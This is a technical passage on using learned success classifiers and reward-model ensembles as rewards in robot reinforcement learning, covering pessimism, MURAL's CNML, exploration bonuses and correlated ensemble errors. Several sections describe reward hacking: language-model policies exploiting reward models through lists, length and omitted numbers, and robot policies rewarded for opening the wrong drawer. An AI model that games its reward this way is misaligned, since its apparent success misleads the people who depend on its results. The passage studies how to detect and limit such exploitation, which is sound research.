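Without a penalty, the failure scores higher than the success seen from a new angle. At $\rho=1$ that success scores higher, but the failure still earns 0.40. At $\rho=3$ only the familiar success keeps its reward, and at $\rho=30$ the classifier has no effect. The best setting depends on how many of the unlabelled successes look familiar. If nearly all of them do, a fairly large $\rho$ removes little of their reward. If most look new, a small $\rho$ leaves false rewards, while a large one gives labels that are hardly better than zero.

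*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies pessimism only to the reward, whereas many offline algorithms are also pessimistic about the value function or about where actions lead. When labels are scarce and unlabelled rollouts are plentiful, the reward is the main unknown, because how actions move the robot can be learned fairly well from the data. The method therefore learns a lower bound on the reward, which many standard algorithms can use, with or without a learned model of motion. The paper proves that large amounts of unlabelled data improve the result, under weaker conditions than comparable methods need, and applies the method to adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

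This should also avoid some double counting. Lowering the reward for a rarely seen state and then taking the minimum over several value functions can reduce the state's value twice for the same lack of data. But pessimism only about the reward gives no protection if the unlabelled rollouts never show what happens after an important action.

### Whether the guarantees hold for images

The confidence set protects against false rewards only if it contains the true weights, and for an image classifier such weights may not exist. Suppose a frozen vision network produces feature vectors 0.01 apart for two images, one of a seated module and one of a module that sits slightly too high. Weights that give the first image a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0 must have a length of at least 100. The standard formula for $\rho$ includes $\sqrt\nu$ times the length of the true weights, so with $\nu=1$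 a valid radius would be at least 100, and all three images in the table would get a label of zero. If the two feature vectors are identical, no weights fit both images, and no radius makes the guarantee valid.

The formula assumes that the features were fixed before anyone collected the labels. If engineers train the whole network instead of freezing its features, the features depend on the labels, and $\Lambda$ no longer measures how much the data constrain the reward.

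The guarantee also assumes that label errors are independent, but consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, and a person who mislabels one will probably mislabel the next. If an engineer enters 200 near-copies of one frame as 200 examples, the width in that direction becomes about 14 times too small, since it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Counting each rollout as one example, or using only a few well-separated frames from each, gives a more accurate width.

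An ensemble does not need fixed features, but the sigmoid can hide its members' disagreement on unfamiliar images. For the earlier image with raw outputs between 6 and 30, the confidence bound $\bar p-c\,\sigma$ reaches zero only when $c$ is about 1,000. At ordinary values of $c$, a false success like this would keep almost its full reward, and raising $c$ would remove the rewards of many true successes long before it removed this one.

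The proofs therefore justify the form of the penalty but not any particular setting of it for camera images. With stored data, an engineer can check a setting directly, because the set of images stays the same while the policy trains. The engineer can draw 200 images at random from those that the cautious rule would reward and label them by hand. If all 200 are successes, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 1.5% of the rewarded images are false successes. That limit applies to the rewarded images as a whole, so a policy that returns mostly to the few false ones could still earn most of its reward from them.

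## How pessimism weakens the signal for exploration

A robot that has never completed its task needs some incentive to move towards states it hasn't reached. A pessimistic ensemble lowers the reward in those states because its members have little data there and tend to disagree.

In the memory module task, the success images show a seated module, and most of the failure images show an arm that has barely started. In between, the robot has to hold the module over the slot and push one end in. A half-inserted module is a failure, so a perfectly accurate classifier would score it near zero. A real network often gives it a middling score because it looks a bit like a success, and this accidental partial reward helps guide the policy toward full insertion. Suppose five ensemble members score the half-inserted module 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, and all of them score the resting arm 0.02. The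 mean score for the half-inserted module is 0.29, well above the resting arm's, but the minimum is only 0.05, so a policy rewarded with the minimum gains little by getting that far.

The first true success may look unfamiliar too. The person who collected the success images probably seated the module neatly each time, while a robot that succeeds by chance may finish with its gripper tilted or a cable in view. If an untrained policy succeeds in one out of 200 rollouts and the ensemble recognises a quarter of those successes, the robot needs about 800 rollouts on average to receive its first reward, instead of 200. At one minute per rollout, that takes over 13 hours instead of just over three.

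### Why the uncertainty doesn't go away

Policy training reinforces actions that lead to reward, so the robot seldom returns to a state where it received none. If a person labels images from recent rollouts, few will show that state. The classifiers in the ensemble therefore continue to disagree about it, so the robot again receives no reward the next time it reaches that state by chance.

False successes are easier to catch than rejected real ones. The policy repeats false successes, so they fill the recent rollouts, and a person who looks at a few will probably notice. A rejected success leaves only a flat training curve, as if the robot had never succeeded.

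False negatives did only moderate harm in the corrupted-detector test in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, but that test didn't include false negatives that last for many frames, as an ensemble's are likely to. To judge how much harm these would do, the paper points to another experiment, in which the robot carried out every command for a fixed time. When that time was too long, the robot ran out of time on tasks with several steps.

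The researchers recommend about four to eight seconds per command, and each trial lasted at most two minutes, which is enough time for 15 eight-second commands. A single command that never registers as complete could use up the whole trial, but a time limit on each command would reduce the time lost. A time limit doesn't help much in reward learning, because if the ensemble rejects the robot's view of the seated module, the robot gets no reward for the rest of that rollout or for any later rollout that ends the same way.

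### Scoring a state as both success and failure

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a classifier's uncertainty to encourage exploration. A person supplies examples of successful states but no failures. The method builds on VICE, an algorithm by Fu and colleagues (2018), which treats every state the policy visits as a failure, retrains the classifier as the policy changes, and uses the logarithm of the success probability as the reward.

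VICE trains its classifier by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. Li and colleagues show the drawback in a two-dimensional maze, where the agent starts at the top left and the successes lie at the bottom right. A network can separate the visited states from the success examples with a sharp boundary anywhere between them, so it may give a nearly zero probability of success to every state the agent can currently reach. In the worst case, it gives zero to all the intermediate states, including those the agent has never visited. They call this classifier overly pessimistic, although it is a single network with no penalty for uncertainty.

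The usual remedies, such as penalizing large weights or stopping training early, make the scores rise more smoothly towards the goal, but the scores then tend to follow straight-line distance. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), an account of the same project, describes how this gives a high reward to places just across a wall from the goal. The agent settles there and never explores beyond the final wall.

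MURAL replaces maximum likelihood with conditional normalised maximum likelihood, or CNML. To score a state $s$, CNML adds it to the training data with the label "success" and fits the classifier, which gives weights $\theta_1$. It then does the same with the label "failure", which gives $\theta_0$. Each fitted classifier assigns a probability to the label it has just learned, and CNML normalises the two:

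$$r(s)=\frac{p_{\theta_1}(1\mid s)}{p_{\theta_1}(1\mid s)+p_{\theta_0}(0\mid s)}$$

If $s$ closely resembles many known failures, the first classifier can't fit the success label without misclassifying those failures. It might assign that label a probability of only 0.05, while the second assigns the failure label 0.99, so the reward is about 0.05. If $s$ is unlike anything in the data, both classifiers fit their labels easily and the reward is close to 0.5.

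The simplest case is a table with a separate probability for each state, so that nothing learned about one state affects another. Suppose state $s$ appears $G$ times among the success examples and the policy has visited it $N$ times. After one more success label, the best-fitting success probability is $(G+1)/(N+G+1)$. After one more failure label, the best-fitting failure probability is $(N+1)/(N+G+1)$. The denominators cancel when CNML normalises, which leaves

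$$r(s)=\frac{G+1}{N+G+2}$$

For a state with no success examples, the reward after $N$ visits is $1/(N+2)$. It is 0.5 before the first visit, 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98, so the agent always gets a higher reward for a state it has visited less. The maximum likelihood reward, $G/(N+G)$, is zero for such a state from the first visit on.

With a tabular classifier, CNML is just a bonus for rarely visited states. A neural network also generalises between similar states, and states near the goal often resemble the success examples. Their reward then falls more slowly than that of other states, which gives the agent a direction to explore in.

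### A faster approximation

CNML has to fit the classifier twice for every state it scores. On Li and colleagues' tasks, this took 15 to 21 seconds per state. They estimate that one round of training with 1,000 steps of experience would take four to six hours. According to Robohub, training a single agent would take over a month.

MURAL shortens this with meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly to new tasks. From $n$ data points it makes $2n$ practice tasks. Each consists of the whole dataset plus one extra copy of a point $x$, labelled either success or failure. Training searches for weights $\theta$ from which one step of gradient descent,

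$$\theta_y=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal D\cup(x,y),\theta\big),$$

is enough to fit the extended dataset, where $\mathcal D$ is the original dataset, $y$ the added label and $\alpha$ the step size. To score a new state, the method takes one step for each label and normalises the two probabilities as before.

This takes about 0.009 seconds per state, compared with 0.0004 for an ordinary classifier. A full round on the mazes takes 39 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for an ordinary classifier and an estimated 4 hours 13 minutes for exact CNML. Li and colleagues report a speed-up over exact CNML of 1,600 to 2,300 times per state. Robohub reports about 400 times, which is close to the ratio for a full round on the mazes.

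The approximation needs some care, because one extra point is easily lost among the others. With 2,048 points in batches of 32, it would appear in only one batch out of 64. Li and colleagues put it in every batch and reduce its weight to keep the overall objective the same. They also give nearby points more influence by multiplying each point's loss by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2.3}{\lambda_{\text{dist}}}\lVert x-x_q\rVert\right)$$

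where $x_q$ is the point being scored. The weight falls to a tenth at distance $\lambda_{\text{dist}}$, which they tuned for each task. This works when the state is a list of positions. A classifier that works from camera images would probably have to measure distance between learned features instead.

### Results on mazes and simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks, with 150 success examples for each. In two, a point moves through a zigzag or spiral maze. In three others, a Sawyer robot arm pushes a puck to a target, lifts a ball to a point high above the table, or opens a door to 45 degrees (within about two degrees counts as success). In the last two, a four-legged robot walks through a maze and a many-fingered hand repositions an object.

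The experiments compared MURAL with VICE and with a method that learns how many steps apart two states are. Another baseline added an exploration bonus to VICE, based on visit counts in the mazes and on random network distillation in the arm tasks. The other baselines were two methods that explore only for novelty, and a standard learning algorithm with either a reward only at the goal or one based on straight-line distance. Over five random seeds, MURAL learned faster than VICE and often reached a higher success rate than most of the other methods. It generally did as well as or better than the hand-designed distance reward.

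Several follow-up tests help explain the result. When the classifier saw only visited states and no success examples, so it could reward only novelty, the agent performed poorly even with an ordinary success classifier added. Replacing meta-learning with one gradient step from ordinary weights also did much worse. Another test shuffled the coordinates of the zigzag maze's 256 cells, so similar coordinates no longer meant nearby places. MURAL still solved this maze in most runs, as the counting formula would suggest, but less efficiently than the original maze. In one maze, the agent had visited only about 70% of the space by the end of training, so it wasn't simply going everywhere.

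Another test gave the agent five success examples at the left end of a maze and hid five rewarded areas on the right, closer to the start. VICE headed left and got stuck. MURAL first moved towards the examples but kept exploring in both directions, found the hidden areas, and then concentrated on them. In this test the agent could also collect the true reward, which a robot with only a success classifier can't do.

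These results show that uncertainty can make a classifier's reward much more useful for exploration. It is less clear how well this carries over to robots that judge success from camera images, because all the experiments were in simulation and the classifiers received positions and angles instead. An unfamiliar position in a maze is usually somewhere new, but an image may be unfamiliar only because the lighting has changed.

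### When uncertainty should raise the reward

The CNML formula for a table is also the average success probability of a Bayesian who starts out thinking that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The standard deviation of that Bayesian's belief is

$$\sigma(s)=\sqrt{\frac{r(s)\,(1-r(s))}{N+G+3}}$$

so the same counts also give a lower confidence bound. The table below uses $c=2$ and replaces negative values with zero.

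| Success examples | Visits | Maximum likelihood | CNML | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | 98 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 98 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

CNML gives an unvisited state five times the reward of a state that the agent has visited 8 times without success. The confidence bound gives both states the same reward, so the agent has no reason to try the new one. CNML pulls the rewards of uncertain states towards 0.5 rather than adding a bonus for uncertainty. This encourages exploration only because nearly all the states that a robot visits early on have much lower rewards.

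MURAL can tolerate this optimism because every visit to a state adds a failure label, so the reward for a false success falls as the policy returns to it. This labeling requires no human effort, but it also marks the robot's real successes as failures. Li and colleagues limit the harm by sampling equal numbers of success examples and visited states to train the classifier. Even so, if one state accounted for all the successes and all the visits in a sample, the formula would give it exactly 0.5, the same as an unseen state.

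If engineers train the classifier once and then freeze it, visiting a state adds no label and does not reduce the uncertainty there. A reward for uncertainty would then permanently attract the robot to unfamiliar states, and the robot would have no reason to leave a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success. Pessimism is safer here, unless the robot gets new labels another way, such as by asking a person.

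The consequences of a failed trial also matter. Suppose an unfamiliar state has a one in ten chance of leading to success, and success would save 200 rollouts. The expected gain from trying it is 20 rollouts. In simulation, a failed attempt uses about one rollout, so the robot should try. If a failure breaks the slot and the repair takes as long as 300 rollouts, the expected loss is 270 rollouts, so the robot should stay away.

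Demonstrations reduce the need for optimism. If they cover the whole path from the table to the slot, a policy that imitates them already reaches the goal some of the time, and its successes look much like those in the training images. An unfamiliar state is then more likely to be a mistake than part of a promising new route. A robot given only a few pictures of the finished task, as in MURAL, has to find the whole route itself.

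Disagreement between classifiers can also help choose what a robot practises, without entering the final reward. *Diversify & Conquer* (2023) trains several classifiers to agree on labelled data but differ on other inputs. It uses them to estimate how similar visited states are to a few examples of the desired outcome, then sets a series of practice goals that lead towards that outcome. Methods that choose goals for novelty alone may keep visiting new places without getting closer to the task. Training the classifiers to differ should also reveal ambiguity that an ordinary ensemble would miss because its members all rely on the same cue.

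### Adding a bonus for exploration

The robot can keep a strict test for success and still explore if it gets a separate reward for visiting new states. The obvious candidate, a bonus proportional to the ensemble's disagreement, doesn't work. With a penalty coefficient $c$ and a bonus coefficient $b$, the total is

$$\bar p-c\,\sigma+b\,\sigma=\bar p-(c-b)\,\sigma$$

which is the same confidence bound with less caution. The bonus has to measure something else, such as how rarely the robot has visited a state. A bonus of $0.5/\sqrt{N}$ is worth 0.5 on the first visit and 0.05 on the hundredth. By then nearly all that remains is the cautious reward, and a false success that the ensemble doubts is no longer attractive.

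Until the bonus fades, it can draw the robot away from finishing the task. One solution is to train two policies from the same rollouts. The first collects data and earns the bonus, while the second learns only from the pessimistic reward and is the one engineers eventually use. This requires an algorithm that can learn from another policy's data, as many robot learning methods can.

MURAL did better than VICE with a novelty bonus, probably because the bonus rewards all new states alike. A robot arm can find many new states by waving around above the table. But the VICE classifier wasn't pessimistic, so the comparison doesn't show how well a bonus would work with a pessimistic ensemble.

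An engineer could also vary the amount of caution during training, starting with $c$ near zero so that half-inserted modules earn partial credit, and raising it once the robot succeeds regularly. An unskilled policy can't reach many of the states that the classifier would mistake for success, so caution may do more harm than good early on. However, the policy might find an easy false success during this period and learn it thoroughly. Raising $c$ later can also take the reward away from real but unfamiliar successes, unless somebody has labelled a few of them by then. If the algorithm stores past rollouts, it has to recalculate their rewards whenever $c$ changes, or it will keep learning from rewards computed with the lower $c$.

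When new labels arrive throughout training, a fixed $c$ may be enough, because the ensemble members come to agree about the states the labels cover and the penalty there shrinks without a schedule for $c$.

### Sampling one member per episode

An ensemble can also guide exploration if the robot picks one member at random at the start of each episode and uses only that member's scores until the episode ends. This approximates posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one plausible belief and acts on it. If three of five members score an unfamiliar view of the memory module above 0.5, the robot has a reason to seek out that view in about 60% of its episodes. If somebody then labels whether the module was seated, training on that label brings the members' scores into agreement. The robot has no reason to seek out familiar failures, because every member scores them low.

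The robot has to keep the same ensemble member for the whole episode. If it picked a new one at every step, the differences between members would average out and it would in effect follow their mean.

Most neural-network policies change only a little after each episode, so a policy trained on a different ensemble member each episode also ends up following roughly the ensemble's mean reward. To avoid this, the robot needs a separate policy for each member, or a way to work out quickly which behaviour the chosen member rewards most.

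Mehta, Habibian and Losey (2024) use the second approach in *Waypoint-Based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*. Their robot learns two waypoints instead of every small movement, for example one where it grips a drawer handle and another to which it pulls the drawer. An ordinary controller moves the arm between them. Ten small networks predict the total reward from the starting situation and the waypoints. For each attempt, the robot samples one or more of the networks, searches for the waypoint they score highest, and tries it. All ten networks then learn from the measured reward. Once the robot moves on to learning the second waypoint, it stops training the networks for the first and chooses the first waypoint by their average score, so it samples networks only for the waypoint it is still exploring.

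On six simulated tasks, the method received more reward than soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same limited number of attempts. Its average reward was 68.8 for lifting a block, compared with 44.3 for soft actor-critic, and 70.4 for stacking one block on another, compared with 12.2. On a real robot arm, the method lifted a block in 16 of 20 trials and opened a drawer at least partly in all 20, while soft actor-critic never completed either task.

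It is hard to say how much of this came from sampling, because every version of the method used it. Versions of the standard algorithms that chose waypoints did badly, so waypoints alone weren't enough. But those versions also had to learn both waypoints at once, which Mehta and colleagues suspect was part of their problem. The robot also received the true reward after every attempt, which soon corrected any network that overestimated a waypoint's reward. With success classifiers, a person or a sensor would have to provide that correction.

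### Keeping several behaviours

A policy can also respond to disagreement by keeping several behaviours, each of which some member favours. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective for this called ROSA. The policy $\pi$ proposes $n$ actions $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$, each reward function $R$ counts only the best of them, and the objective averages over the reward functions:

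$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb E_{R}\big[\max_i R(Y_i)\big]\Big]$$

Suppose one reward function accepts only action A, another accepts only action B, and both are equally likely to be right. If the policy chooses A with probability $p$, its average reward is 0.5 whatever $p$ is, so ordinary training has no reason to keep both actions. With two proposals, the first function is satisfied with probability $1-(1-p)^2$ and the second with probability $1-p^2$. The objective is their average,

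$$J=\tfrac12\big[1-(1-p)^2+1-p^2\big]=\tfrac12+p(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p=0.5$. More generally, if each of $m$ equally likely reward functions accepts a different single action, the best policy chooses each of those actions with probability $1/m$. This is true for any $n$ of at least two.

GX-Chen and colleagues compared ROSA with pessimistic ensembles by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. Eight judges scored every answer, each giving a reward of 1 if the answer matched that judge's target. Either six, three or one of the judges had the correct target, and the training gave no indication of which. ROSA worked better with the unreliable judges than ordinary training, or training on the minimum of the eight rewards or on their mean minus one standard deviation. On unseen competition problems from AIME 2025, ROSA-trained models were also more likely to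 produce at least one correct answer in several attempts.

The test's design put the pessimistic rules at a particular disadvantage. A correct answer always failed the judges with wrong targets, and a wrong answer always failed the judges with the correct target, so the minimum was zero for every answer and gave the model nothing to learn from. The confidence bound, which is the mean minus one standard deviation, did better with six correct judges, where a correct answer received $0.75-0.43=0.32$. With three, a correct answer received $0.375-0.484=-0.11$, which is less than the zero for an answer that no judge accepted. When the members give only yes-or-no scores, the bound is positive only if more than half of the scores are yes.

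Success classifiers trained on the same images rarely disagree this much about a familiar success, so the experiment probably overstates the harm pessimism would do to a robot's learning on familiar views. It better models a first success seen from an unfamiliar angle, where most members may be wrong. ROSA would preserve that behaviour, along with any false success that some member accepts, and labels could then show which successes are real. But GX-Chen and colleagues developed ROSA for problems with a single decision, such as writing one answer. Applying it to a robot would mean treating a whole rollout as one action and collecting several rollouts from similar starting positions for every update.

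## Errors that ensemble members share

A pessimistic ensemble lowers the reward where its members disagree. If all members mistake the same failure for a success, they agree, and the robot gets the full reward. The protection therefore depends on how often the members make the same mistakes. If they often do, adding more members hardly helps.

### How correlation weakens the minimum

Let $e_k$ be member $k$'s error on a state, meaning its score minus the correct score. Suppose every member's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The simplest model with these properties gives each member a shared error $c$ plus an error $u_k$ of its own, all independent of one another:

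$$e_k=c+u_k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(c)=\rho\sigma^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(u_k)=(1-\rho)\sigma^2$$

Averaging $K$ members divides the variance of their own errors by $K$ but leaves the shared error as it was:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

As the ensemble grows, this variance falls towards $\rho\sigma^2$ but never below it. The spread between members does not include the shared error $c$, because subtracting one member's score from another's cancels it. The sample variance of the scores, computed with $K-1$ in the denominator, is $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ on average.

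The minimum equals $c$ plus the lowest of the members' own errors. If those errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of $K$ lies on average $m_K$ standard deviations below zero, where $m_5\approx1.16$. This gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_k e_k\Big]=-m_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The table shows the results for five members, in units of $\sigma$. The last column is the number of independent members whose mean would be equally accurate, $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$.

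| Correlation $\rho$ | Standard deviation of the mean's error | Visible spread | Average drop from taking the minimum | Equivalent independent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

At $\rho=0.9$, the minimum of five lies only $0.37\sigma$ below the mean on average, against $1.16\sigma$ for independent members. A larger penalty may not fix this, because the size of the drop depends only on the members' individual errors. If those errors are equally large across states, a state that all members overrate loses no more on average than a state they score correctly, so it still scores higher. A larger penalty does help if shared and individual errors tend to be large in the same states. That is plausible for camera images, since both kinds of error can be larger on an image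 unlike the training data.

In the earlier calculation for the "stay inside" grid, taking the minimum of five networks with independent errors reduced the largest false reward from about 2.7 to 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9 instead, the largest false reward is about 2.6 with the mean and 2.3 with the minimum, so five networks are barely better than one.

Yes-or-no classifiers have the same problem. Suppose each of five classifiers wrongly accepts 5% of failures. If they err independently, all five accept only about 3 in 10 million failures. But if every member accepts the same 4% of failures, a unanimous vote also accepts about 4%, even with a hundred such members.

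Two members in this example have an error correlation of about 0.79, but correlations between pairs don't determine how often all members err together. Afrin and Shihab (2026) cite a result by Chen (2026) to this effect in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose three members each accept 5% of failures, and any two of them have 2% in common. A unanimous vote accepts 2% of failures if all three members share the same 2%, but none if each pair shares a separate 2%. The correlations are identical in both cases, so an engineer should count unanimous errors directly to predict how well a unanimous vote will do.

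### Where shared errors come from

Ensemble members usually learn from the same labels, including the wrong ones. If the person labelling the images counts a memory module as seated before its latch has closed, every member learns to accept that state. Members also share any gaps in the labelled data. If no labelled failure shows the module in the wrong slot, the rule "the module is in a slot" fits the data as well as "the module is in the right slot", and it is probably easier to learn.

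Ensemble members that share a backbone can also all fail to distinguish a success from a failure if the backbone's features don't separate the two. Members that share only a camera can fail in the same way if the image doesn't show the difference. Retraining with new random seeds doesn't fix these errors. A different backbone or a second camera can help, but neither adds kinds of failure that are missing from the training data.

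Two recent robot reward models share several of these causes. Robometer and the model that *RoboReward* (2026) introduced both start from versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. Their training data also overlap, since both include rollouts from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data, and from the RoboArena evaluations.

*Robometer* also describes an attempt to supply the missing negatives by pairing videos with instructions for other tasks and training the model to predict zero progress. But the pairs came from a collection of over a million rollouts, so the other task probably involved a different scene or action in most cases. A model can reject such a pair without learning which of two similar drawers an instruction means.

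Measurements of shared error come mainly from language models that judge text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Its main panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones.

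*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check labels for online shopping. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Diversity between families helps, but the 21 judges together were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any single judge.

If the errors of five ensemble members had a correlation of 0.36, the five would be about as useful as two members with independent errors. The correlation among success classifiers could be higher or lower, but its value on a test set may matter little, because a policy trained on a unanimous vote receives false rewards only from failures that every member classifies as successes. The policy will learn to produce those failures, even if they were rare in the test images.

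### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of a shared backbone in language models. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds to get 25 reward models for each task and size.

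On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when a reward model chose the best of several answers, other models with the same pretraining tended to overrate its choices too, while models with different pretraining rated them much lower. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining picked different ones more than half the time.

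The study compared two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with members that had different pretraining seeds and one with members that differed only in fine-tuning. On Reddit post summaries, at the largest model size, the summaries chosen by the first kind's mean score beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the second kind and 85.3% for an average single reward model. A larger reward model judged the summaries, but it had learned from the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors it was meant to detect. A language model that hadn't seen those data found more exploitation in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

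Ensembles whose members had different pretraining still left five exploits in place. On the helpful-assistant task, about half of the trained policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it easy to avoid contradicting the source. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

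A more cautious rule for combining the members' rewards might have prevented some of these exploits. The ensemble in this analysis averaged the rewards, and only three of its five members, when used alone, produced policies that wrote lists about half the time. The factuality exploit looks harder to prevent, because training on any one of the five members led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

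Few robotics laboratories can afford to pretrain a vision-language model five times. They can instead combine models from different developers, but these models may have learned from much of the same data.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores can detect an error they all share. Write member $k$'s score for a candidate as $r_k=q+b_k+e_k$, where $q$ is its true quality, $b_k$ a constant offset and $e_k$ the error. For any function $h$ that averages zero over the candidates, replace $q$ by $q+h$ and every $e_k$ by $e_k-h$. The scores stay exactly the same:

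$$(q+h)+b_k+(e_k-h)=q+b_k+e_k$$

Suppose all five ensemble members give an image a success score of 0.95. They may be right that the module is seated, or the module may lie across the slot and all five may be wrong by the same amount. To tell these cases apart, the engineer needs outside evidence, such as a person's label or a force sensor reading, or a further assumption about the errors.

They also calculate how much a search can gain from the errors that survive averaging. Suppose a program scores $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Let $v$ be the variance of the mean's error $\bar e$, and assume that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with that variance. For any $\lambda>0$,

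$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_i\bar e_i\Big]\le\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda\bar e_i}\big]\le\frac{\log N}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log N/v}$, which gives a limit of $\sqrt{2v\log N}$, apart from the constant offset, on how far the chosen candidate's score exceeds its true quality. For 1,000 candidates and five members, this limit is $1.7\sigma$ if the members' errors are independent and $3.6\sigma$ if their correlation is 0.9, compared with $3.7\sigma$ for a single member.

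The limit assumes that the scores share a common scale and that their errors average zero over the candidates. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search that reacts to earlier scores, provided the errors still average zero given everything that came before. They exclude policy training in which this condition can fail. A robot policy in training moves towards states that the ensemble overrates, so the ensemble's errors probably stop averaging zero early on, which would make the limit too optimistic.

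Afrin and Shihab compared aggregation rules on 120 school mathematics problems, with five judges choosing among 32 answers to each from a small language model. The minimum chose a correct answer 10.8% of the time and the mean 10.0%, a difference of one problem. This is weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter, because only 41% of the problems had any correct answer among the 32. Five judges did better than one by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the chosen answer's score overstated its quality by less.

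Mistakes in outside labels look exactly like errors that all members share, since a wrong label makes every member seem wrong at once. Two sets of labels with independent mistakes can solve this, because taking the covariance between each member's apparent errors under one set and under the other removes the label noise. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee from this idea, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

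### Two reward models and the wrong drawer

The Robometer paper reports that, during training on a real robot arm, RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm had picked up the wrong object. These false positives ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake. The starting policy completed the task in 20% of attempts. Training with RoboReward raised this to 55%, and training with Robometer raised it to 85%, each over 20 trials. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

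Robometer makes the same kind of mistake on the drawer task of Luo and colleagues. In their main experiment, success means opening the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. A wrong-drawer failure is a failure in which the arm pulls the upper drawer, which is already partly open, more than 20 mm further. The starting policy had only imitated demonstrations, and it had a success rate of 17.2% and a wrong-drawer rate of 14.1%. Their other drawer results came from a starting policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Every training run used the same algorithm and the same number of rollouts. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

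| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both learned rewards appeared to work when judged by success rate alone. Only the reward differed between these runs and those trained on the simulator's measure, so the comparison shows that the reward caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues repeated the Robometer and simulator conditions three more times each. Wrong-drawer failures increased more in each of the eight Robometer runs than in any of the eight runs on the simulator's measure.

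Wrong-drawer failures also increased after training on Robometer when the policies were run on a real Franka arm, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. These failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The two trained groups differed in wrong-drawer failures by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so it is fairly certain that the rate was higher with Robometer, but the size of the difference is uncertain. On videos of the starting policy's trials, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures and only 0.34 for real successes.

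To find out what the models had missed, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 stored rollouts with different instructions. Robometer's scores fell almost to zero when the instruction was to pick up a cup, so it does use the instruction. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average of 0.75 to rollouts that had opened the middle drawer and only 0.60 to those that had opened the top one. RoboReward made the same mistake, averaging 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one on its scale from 1 to 5. Both models recognise that a drawer has opened but can't tell whether it is the one in the instruction.

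A simple correction also failed because of this error. Luo and colleagues subtracted the score for the top-drawer instruction from the score for the requested one, but the difference ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 19% of the time, much worse than chance.

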